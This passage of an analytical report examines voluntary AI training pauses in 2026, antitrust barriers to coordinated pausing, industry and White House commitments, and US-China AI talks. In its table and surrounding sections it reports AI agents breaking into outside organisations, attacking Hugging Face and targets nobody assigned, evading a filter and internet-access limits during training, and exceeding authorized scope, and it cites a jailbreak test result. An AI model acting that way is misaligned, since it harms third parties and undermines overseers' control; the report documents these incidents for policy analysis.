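| Companies share safety research or test results | An agreement about research, with no limit on output | Usually a matter for the rule of reason |
| Each company signs a separate contract with a common auditor, which runs the tests and triggers pauses | One company's failed test stops another's work | Easier to defend than a direct agreement, but it still works like a joint restraint |
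| Companies sign a pausing agreement | A direct promise to stop | High, with a real chance that a court would call it illegal per se |

To hold, a pause needs commitments, notice to rivals, verification and a penalty for cheating, and each of these is also good evidence of an unlawful agreement. Courts may not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the market. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

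In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a careful rival comes close to building human-level AI first, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting would presumably need the rival's consent, and Felstead thinks the resulting arrangement could count as an agreement to restrict output.

### What the law already allows

Antitrust law leaves far more room for cooperation short of an agreement to stop, and companies that blame it for how little they do together overstate its limits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research findings. Courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason and limit damages to the actual loss. A second round of the 2025 exercise, even on unreleased models, would have a good claim to this protection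 if the companies designed it carefully, but the Act would not protect an agreement on when to release those models.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further, exempting the exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in reading it to cover relevant AI safety research, but would prefer Congress to say so expressly. Technical signs of an attack like the one on Hugging Face seem to fit the existing wording better than most safety research does. The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared information for more than a year under terms their lawyers helped to write. This makes it harder to argue that antitrust law rules out all cooperation, though it doesn't show how a court would rule.

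Companies can also pause without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of stopping, a firm sometimes gains by stopping first because a rational rival then finds it worthwhile to follow. Felstead and Anthropic both think that one company stopping alone would achieve little, and they are right if the others carry on. Anthropic has come close to announcing a policy of following, writing that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other frontier developers verifiably did so. But if every company waits for the others, none will stop. Companies would also have to take care that they really were deciding separately, since courts can infer an agreement from how competitors behave.

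The authorities have done little to reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the Commission's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. They do not seem to have issued final guidance by December 2026. A group of companies could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and request a "business review", a statement of the department's view of the plan. A review would be slow and would not bind private plaintiffs, but the option to request one would test whether the companies want an answer.

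Such a request may become more useful. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing an industry body in September. It could set common safety standards, perhaps with checkpoints that models must pass as they become more capable. A shared test would be fairly easy to defend, but a body that could also tell its members to stop would be much closer to the agreement Felstead warns about.

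Congress could remove most of the problem by requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Felstead doubts that it will do so soon. He also rightly opposes a general exemption for AI companies, because a handful of large firms allowed to decide together when to release new products could use safety as an excuse to keep prices up and smaller competitors out.

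## The training pauses of July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each paused some training or held back a model, although no law or agreement required them to. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also called on the whole industry to slow down. These months are therefore a rough test of whether one developer's restraint leads its rivals to hold back too. The formal models suggest that the rivals' response matters a great deal, because a firm that slows down loses ground unless others follow.

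A pause counts as a response to a rival only if the company slowed down because the rival had. A company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers would probably stop even if it had no competitors.

### What stopped and what carried on

The table lists the known cases in which developers paused or delayed work, or shelved a release, for safety reasons. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which gives a model its basic abilities.

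| When | What stopped | For how long | Stated reason | What continued | What rivals did in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Internal work on Astra that met stricter controls | Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models; Meta and xAI released new models |
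| Announced 31 August | Anthropic: outside cyber tests and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Better security and alignment, after its models broke into three organisations | Product releases, including Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Mentioned 15 September | Meta: release of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns | A smaller Muse model was already out | Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
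| Late September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | End date unclear | An agent got round limits on internet access during training | Apparently, products already on sale | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI: planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date known | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
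| November to January | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Safer model weights and better alignment, with no incident behind it | Smaller research runs, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November | OpenAI proposed common limits but announced no matching delay |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Risk of misuse | Models already on general release | Too early to tell |

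The dates of OpenAI's summer pause are not entirely clear. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman as saying that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) covered the announcement of 18 August. Both articles may describe the same pause.

Accounts of the September pause differ as well. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI attributed it to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent got past a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It does not seem to have announced when it resumed, but Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la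 superintelligenza* notes that it unveiled more powerful models in the following months.

Meta's delay is known mainly because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned it while arguing against an industry-wide slowdown, ETV Bharat reported. Meta had already said in early August that a badly configured test had given one of its Muse models access to the internet and that the model had hacked an outside firm, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

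Google has no row in the table. On 18 September it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its cyber skills. KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. Google does not seem to have announced a pause in response. United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, but this does not appear to have been a safety measure. So not every developer that had an incident paused, at least publicly.

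### The employees' letter

The first call for a wider slowdown came in July, when 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of signatories, and *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that they included Amodei and several companies' co-founders and chief scientists.

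The letter asked for less than its title suggests. It asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technology and rules that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and no signatory promised that their own company would slow down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability, which only governments could do.

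Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that surviving it would require coordination.

Critics called the letter naive about China and an attempt at regulatory capture, in which leading companies would write the rules for everyone else. They also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. Most signers have an easy answer, since a researcher cannot halt her employer's training runs, and if she resigns the company can hire someone else. The question is harder for signers who run companies. Amodei could have delayed a model in July, and he did delay one by the autumn.

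### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Altman was discussing a slowdown before Amodei published his essay. Drawing on Bloomberg, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that Altman had talked at a staff meeting about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

The next day, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He had thought the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was premature. According to Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Amodei's reason was that the models of the time could neither act as coherent agents nor deceive anyone, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones.

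Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. AI systems were beginning to help build their successors, which could make progress too fast for researchers to follow. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents had also attacked targets nobody had given them. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same fault could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that even an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the risk.

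Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to the first, the one step it could take alone. Amodei said that some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards together while Congress worked on a law.

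Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Musk promised nothing, and xAI does not seem to have announced its own pause by December.

The statements resemble a commander's intent that several officers have approved without deciding what it requires them to do. Amodei used "pacing" to mean continuing to train models while leaving enough time to make them safe and have outsiders confirm that they are. Altman later wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people. A company could sincerely support either idea and still release its next model on schedule.

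### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after news of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

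The accord covers more of the industry than the exchange between Amodei and Altman did, because Google, Meta and xAI also signed it. It also came from Trump, who has real authority over all of them. But none of its measures limits how fast a company trains or releases its models. Trump was the person best placed to make slowing down a common purpose, and he declined to do so, vowing on the same day never to "stifle" AI. Amodei nevertheless credits the accord with advocating steps similar to his own for the whole industry.

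### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposed limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. Anthropic had decided that it needed better security and alignment for the next generation of models. Amodei stressed that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

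UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue during the delay, and Amodei says they will make up for some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to security, safety and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic has also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws and trains sensitive models on isolated computers. If Amodei is not satisfied in January, the delay will continue.

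Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a government agency able to extend the period. Anthropic's own waiting period is about a sixth to a quarter as long, which shows roughly how long he thinks the company can wait while its competitors do not.

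The waiting period is one of five proposals for legislation. The others would require risk assessments; testing and audits by the government or licensed organizations; embedded evaluators; and a limit on the overall pace of development. The law could set that limit by capping the computing power companies use for new capabilities, or by barring them from training or deploying models above certain levels without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second approach and would let an agency set the levels. States could impose stricter rules, and a company that obeyed the law could still be sued for harm it caused.

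A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They wanted proof of adequate safeguards at each new level and limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Those limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

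Their statement looks like a reply to Amodei, but OpenAI's chief scientist had already proposed shared limits the week before. Constantin notes that the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. OpenAI did not offer to match Anthropic's six weeks, and neither company promised to slow down further if the other did.

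### What the companies admit

Both companies say they cannot slow the race by themselves. OpenAI writes that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and gives this as one reason for shared standards. Amodei told readers not to trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and believes that only a law would make every developer comply.

He also rejects a full stop, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. Better verification could change Amodei's mind if he objects only to stopping alone, but no amount of trust between companies would produce a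 universal pause if he would reject that too.

These admissions fit the formal models fairly well, but a company that says it cannot stop unless the others do also has an excuse to carry on. Anthropic's delay does not follow this logic, because the company slowed down even though Google was releasing one model after another.

### What restraint cost

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Amodei published his essay eleven days later. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical personal newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, which said it had recently put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Anthropic listed this among the risks of buying its shares, and warned that safety measures could slow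 its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

The newsletter takes the different presentation as a sign of marketing, which it may have been. But the prospectus also makes the delay more believable, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in such a document. For this reason, the newsletter accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

On 30 November Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, a copy of the Associated Press story. MSCI was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which obliged index funds to buy them. The delay was also already in the prospectus, so the price should have reflected most of its cost before the essay came out. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors rewarded the company for its caution.

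The delay has cost Anthropic little in sales so far. Reuters, citing a source, put the company's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion at the end of July. That is about $7.5 billion every six weeks, and putting off pretraining doesn't interrupt it. Customers got Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the share sale. The delay will cost Anthropic sales later if its next model arrives after a competitor's. Holding back a finished model costs more. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the market between February and June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

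OpenAI's incentives were mixed too. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reports. OpenAI may therefore have lost less by pausing a training run, if it could use the same machines to serve paying customers. At the end of the month it was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters, and another public accident could have made that money harder to raise.

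Avoiding a disaster is in a developer's commercial interest, especially when it is selling shares, so it may stop training for a few weeks without expecting anything from its rivals. That doesn't make the pauses insincere, but they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if stopping meant losing the lead.

### The case against a slowdown

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture its regulators. UA.News reports that critics found new support for this view in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. An Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise the draft, particularly on whether federal rules would override state laws.

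Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made the investor's version of this complaint. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his argument that rules only companies with armies of lawyers can satisfy will protect the companies that helped write them. He also objects that Amodei wants to control AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. This objection is fair because, according to the theory of delegation, handing a decision to a government with a stronger bias than the company's makes matters worse.

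The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He thinks companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public and voters are wary of the industry. He may be too reassuring, because an agency still has to write the details after a law is passed in public. But the charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory audits and risk reports weigh more heavily on small firms, while a waiting period for models that advance the frontier mostly restrains the leaders, including Anthropic, and gives others time to catch up.

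Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, raised a different objection at a conference in Paris in June 2025. He said he disagreed with most of what Amodei said about AI, and argued that the safe way to develop it was in the open, where others could examine the work. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. Nvidia also sells the chips that developers train on, so a slowdown would reduce its sales. It still signed the White House accord, which did not call for a slowdown.

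Zuckerberg seems to argue that companies can already make these decisions one at a time, as Meta did with Muse. This works when a developer finds faults in its own model and wants to fix them before customers see them. It does not help when a company believes a delay would be wise but expects to lose its market by waiting, which is the problem OpenAI and Anthropic say they have.

Trump has given less detailed reasons. He said in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country was not going to put on the brakes. His administration's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and on that view any American slowdown helps China. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead for safety, if it also restricts China's access to advanced chips.

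### Whether anyone returned the restraint

No pause in the second half of 2026 was clearly a response to a rival's pause. OpenAI paused twice after its own agents misbehaved, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Anthropic suspended some of its training in the summer after finding that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta attributed its pause to concerns about its own model.

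This falls well short of the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, under which one developer's failed test leads the others to pause too. In July and August, probably only alarm spread between developers. Nine days after OpenAI said publicly that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic announced the results of a search through 141,000 of its own test runs, then halted outside cyber tests. The attack may well have prompted that search. If so, Anthropic learned from a competitor's accident, which is valuable, but it did not agree to give up competitive ground because OpenAI had.

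Anthropic's delay from November to January is the best candidate for returned restraint, because no new incident at the company explains it. Anthropic made the decision before 26 October, possibly only weeks after OpenAI's September pause. Amodei does not present the delay as a response to that pause, and says Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard. But when one company slows down, another loses less ground by doing the same. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn through its own safety problems. Anthropic could have taken this into account without saying so, and the public record does not show whether it did.

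OpenAI did match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. It made the same promise within hours and carried it out, on narrower terms, in November. Amodei calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top" and explains it through recruitment. When Anthropic hires someone who also had offers from other companies, he asks the new employee to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices led them to choose it. Once a few people have done so, he says, the other companies take much more interest in the practice. Recruitment gives rivals a selfish reason to copy each other, so the imitation doesn't depend on trust.

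thezvi worries that candidates might praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would mislead the companies they turned down. A more serious limit is that the method suits practices that job candidates can see and that cost a company little in competition. Nobody choosing between two offers can easily tell how fast each company is training its models. Amodei also concedes that the race works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

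Timing may partly explain why competitors did not respond to the pauses. OpenAI gave details of its two-week summer pause on 18 August, when it was probably over or nearly so, and a competitor that heard about it then could no longer reciprocate. Anthropic's delay first became public in a line of a prospectus and was not widely known until 30 November, when it had perhaps five weeks left. Google, OpenAI or xAI might still delay a training run in response, though none had said it would by early December. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, before Anthropic's delay was widely known, so the launch is weak evidence of how Google would respond to it.

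The public record also lacks the information rivals would most need. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and outsiders won't be able to tell when pretraining begins unless the company or its evaluators tell them. Another LessWrong reader suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would expose a fake pause, which might happen, but a rival deciding whether to slow down can hardly rely on it. Google may have postponed training runs without announcing it, in which case it looks less careful in the public record than it was.

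## The United States and China

Opponents of an American slowdown argue that China would use the time to catch up. That argument would be much weaker if the two governments could jointly restrain their developers, which is the third step in Amodei's plan. But the United States and China have no higher authority to set a common purpose for them, and they start with far less in common than NATO's members had in Afghanistan.

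### The road to the September agreement

The two countries held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023 at Woodside, California, and agreed to continue them in Switzerland in 2024. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), four people who attended the Swiss meeting recalled that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides still agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

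The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led what UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* describes as the first round of a new AI dialogue. It took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, after which the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

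Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the White House's account, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese government's.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
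| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement on the list |

The passages on the dialogue and the channel are nearly identical, so officials had evidently negotiated them. The disagreement over the name is minor, but it shows how each side handles the other's claims. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and neither confirmed nor denied Trump's claim about Xi.

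The American and Chinese accounts differed similarly after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent said both had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and called this a major achievement. He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower category. In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control but did not mention the armed forces. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

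Even a written promise of this kind would be hard to rely on. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in the decision, and no one can tell by satellite whether he thought about it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

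The channel is more promising, because each side would want the other's warnings. Suppose an American company's agents accidentally got into the control systems of a Chinese power station. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel that officials on both sides already knew and used would help.

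But the two governments would first have to agree on when to use the channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the attack on it would have fit Triolo's description, but perhaps not Chan's. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

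Triolo also notes that both countries would need to require companies to report serious incidents to their own government. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. California gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, while Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents can require a report within hours. Neither kind of rule would have produced a prompt warning about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI took nine days to trace it to its own agents. If the target had been a Chinese hospital, American officials would have had nothing to tell Beijing through the channel for more than a week, while Chinese investigators examined an attack from American computers.

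The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, UDN reports. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, proposed a more demanding agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a party that fails to report. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

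A further round of talks would therefore count as progress on shared doctrine if it produced a written definition of an incident, a deadline for the first warning and a named office in each country. It would count as common training only if those offices then practised using the channel. The finance and trade officials who have led the dialogue so far can negotiate these terms, but they are unlikely to be the people who respond to a warning.

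The military hotline between the two countries is a discouraging precedent. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made limited use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A new working group of defence officials met in Washington in early November 2026. The AI channel might last longer if both sides treat it as a technical service and keep it separate from diplomatic protests, but neither has promised to keep it open in a crisis.

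### Chips

The Chinese delegates in Switzerland turned to export controls because they saw them as a better guide to American intentions than anything said about safety. Washington restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips, which developers need in large numbers to train and run their models. In November 2026, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said they had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, though he thought they were "probably many years behind" in that effort.

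On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures.

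The United States imposed the controls because it believes its lead protects it. They also make a safety proposal harder for China to accept, because a limit on training would most hurt a country trying to catch up with fewer chips. American policy also looks negotiable. Trump put off tougher limits before the summit, telling reporters he did not want to "insult China just before you get there", and suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington adjusts its controls to suit the trade talks as well as its security.

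The controls have not stopped the safety talks, however. In 2024 the Chinese side treated export controls as a reason to avoid discussing runaway AI, but in 2026 it agreed to the dialogue and kept to it while protesting against the new rule. Bessent said the presidents did not even discuss the spying allegations around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia.

### Accusations of copying

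American developers also accuse Chinese ones of copying their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies often use this standard technique to make smaller versions of their own models, but the dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

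DeepSeek had already responded to a similar suspicion about OpenAI's models in a paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers said they had trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and electronic books. Some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but the researchers said they had not included those answers on purpose. This response concerns an earlier model and a different company, so it doesn't address Anthropic's charge.

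Anthropic based its accusation on its own records of who had used Claude, which outsiders can't inspect. The scale it describes is hard to explain as ordinary use, but its figures don't measure how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models. The dispute affects safety either way, because a company that fears copying will hide its models' reasoning and screen foreign users more closely, which makes it harder for researchers in the other country to test its models.

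### Similar risks, different duties

Chinese and Western documents on frontier AI name many of the same dangers. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close links to the government. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and be open about their models' limits. The commitments resemble those made in Seoul, which the Beijing company Zhipu had also signed, but do not include setting thresholds at which a company would stop.

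The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published in July 2025, includes thresholds. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, manipulation and loss of control, which are close to the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice.

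China's binding measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with illegal content, discrimination and personal data, and require output to reflect "core socialist values". Under them, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The second edition of the government's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, issued in September 2025, paid more attention to loss of control and the risk of AI helping people develop weapons, but it is non-binding guidance.

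| Rules | Who has to follow them | What happens when a model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese industry commitments | Companies that signed | No agreed point at which to stop |
| Shanghai framework | Nobody, unless a developer adopts it | Suspension at a red line |
| Chinese generative AI measures | Public services in China | The authorities can hold up a launch, mostly on other grounds |
| California's law | Large frontier developers | The company follows its own published framework |
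| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed | The company applies its own risk tiers |

The Chinese government can stop a domestic product before launch more easily than the US government can, but it built that power largely to control speech. American developers have published more detailed plans for catastrophic risks than Chinese developers have, but they mostly decide for themselves when those plans require them to stop. If officials in either country learned that a model in the other had reached a dangerous level, they could not predict what its developer would do.

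The overlap in risk categories still gives negotiators something to build on. In July 2025, the Shanghai researchers tested Chinese and American models against their own red and yellow lines and found that none had crossed a red line in any area or reached the yellow line for cyberattacks. Fourteen months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its highest level for cyber capability. Without waiting for a treaty, researchers could evaluate the same model under both systems to see whether it falls into equivalent categories.

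### Joint testing without China

Government institutes have begun to do this kind of work, but China takes no part. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

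The network has run three joint exercises that bear on common training:

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | A Llama model from Meta, on general knowledge, several languages and made-up facts | Small differences in how each institute ran a test could affect the results |
| Second, 2025 | Two openly available models, in ten languages | Safeguards varied between languages and kinds of harm, and automated graders were not equally reliable in every language |
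| Third, 2025 | AI agents, on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity | How to design and run such tests, which mattered more to the participants than the models' scores |

In these exercises, people from several governments ran the same tests, compared their results and changed their methods. This is closer to common training than the single exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, though the tests did not rehearse a response to an emergency. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), the published account of the third exercise, lists nine participating members, not including the United States. The network's common practice is therefore mostly among governments that do not host the leading developers.

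China set up a counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025, but it is not a member of the network. American and Chinese researchers instead test each other's models separately. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The finding is useful to anyone choosing a model, but DeepSeek had no part in the tests, and the Center, a government office, presented the finding as a reason to prefer American AI.

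An exercise like the second one may be an easy place to start. Its ten languages included Mandarin and Cantonese, and the institutes could test models that anyone may download. Chinese researchers could repeat that work, or join a new round, without learning anything secret about an American model. A test of dangerous biological knowledge would be much harder to share, since the questions themselves might help someone build a weapon.

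### A shared danger and a lead worth keeping

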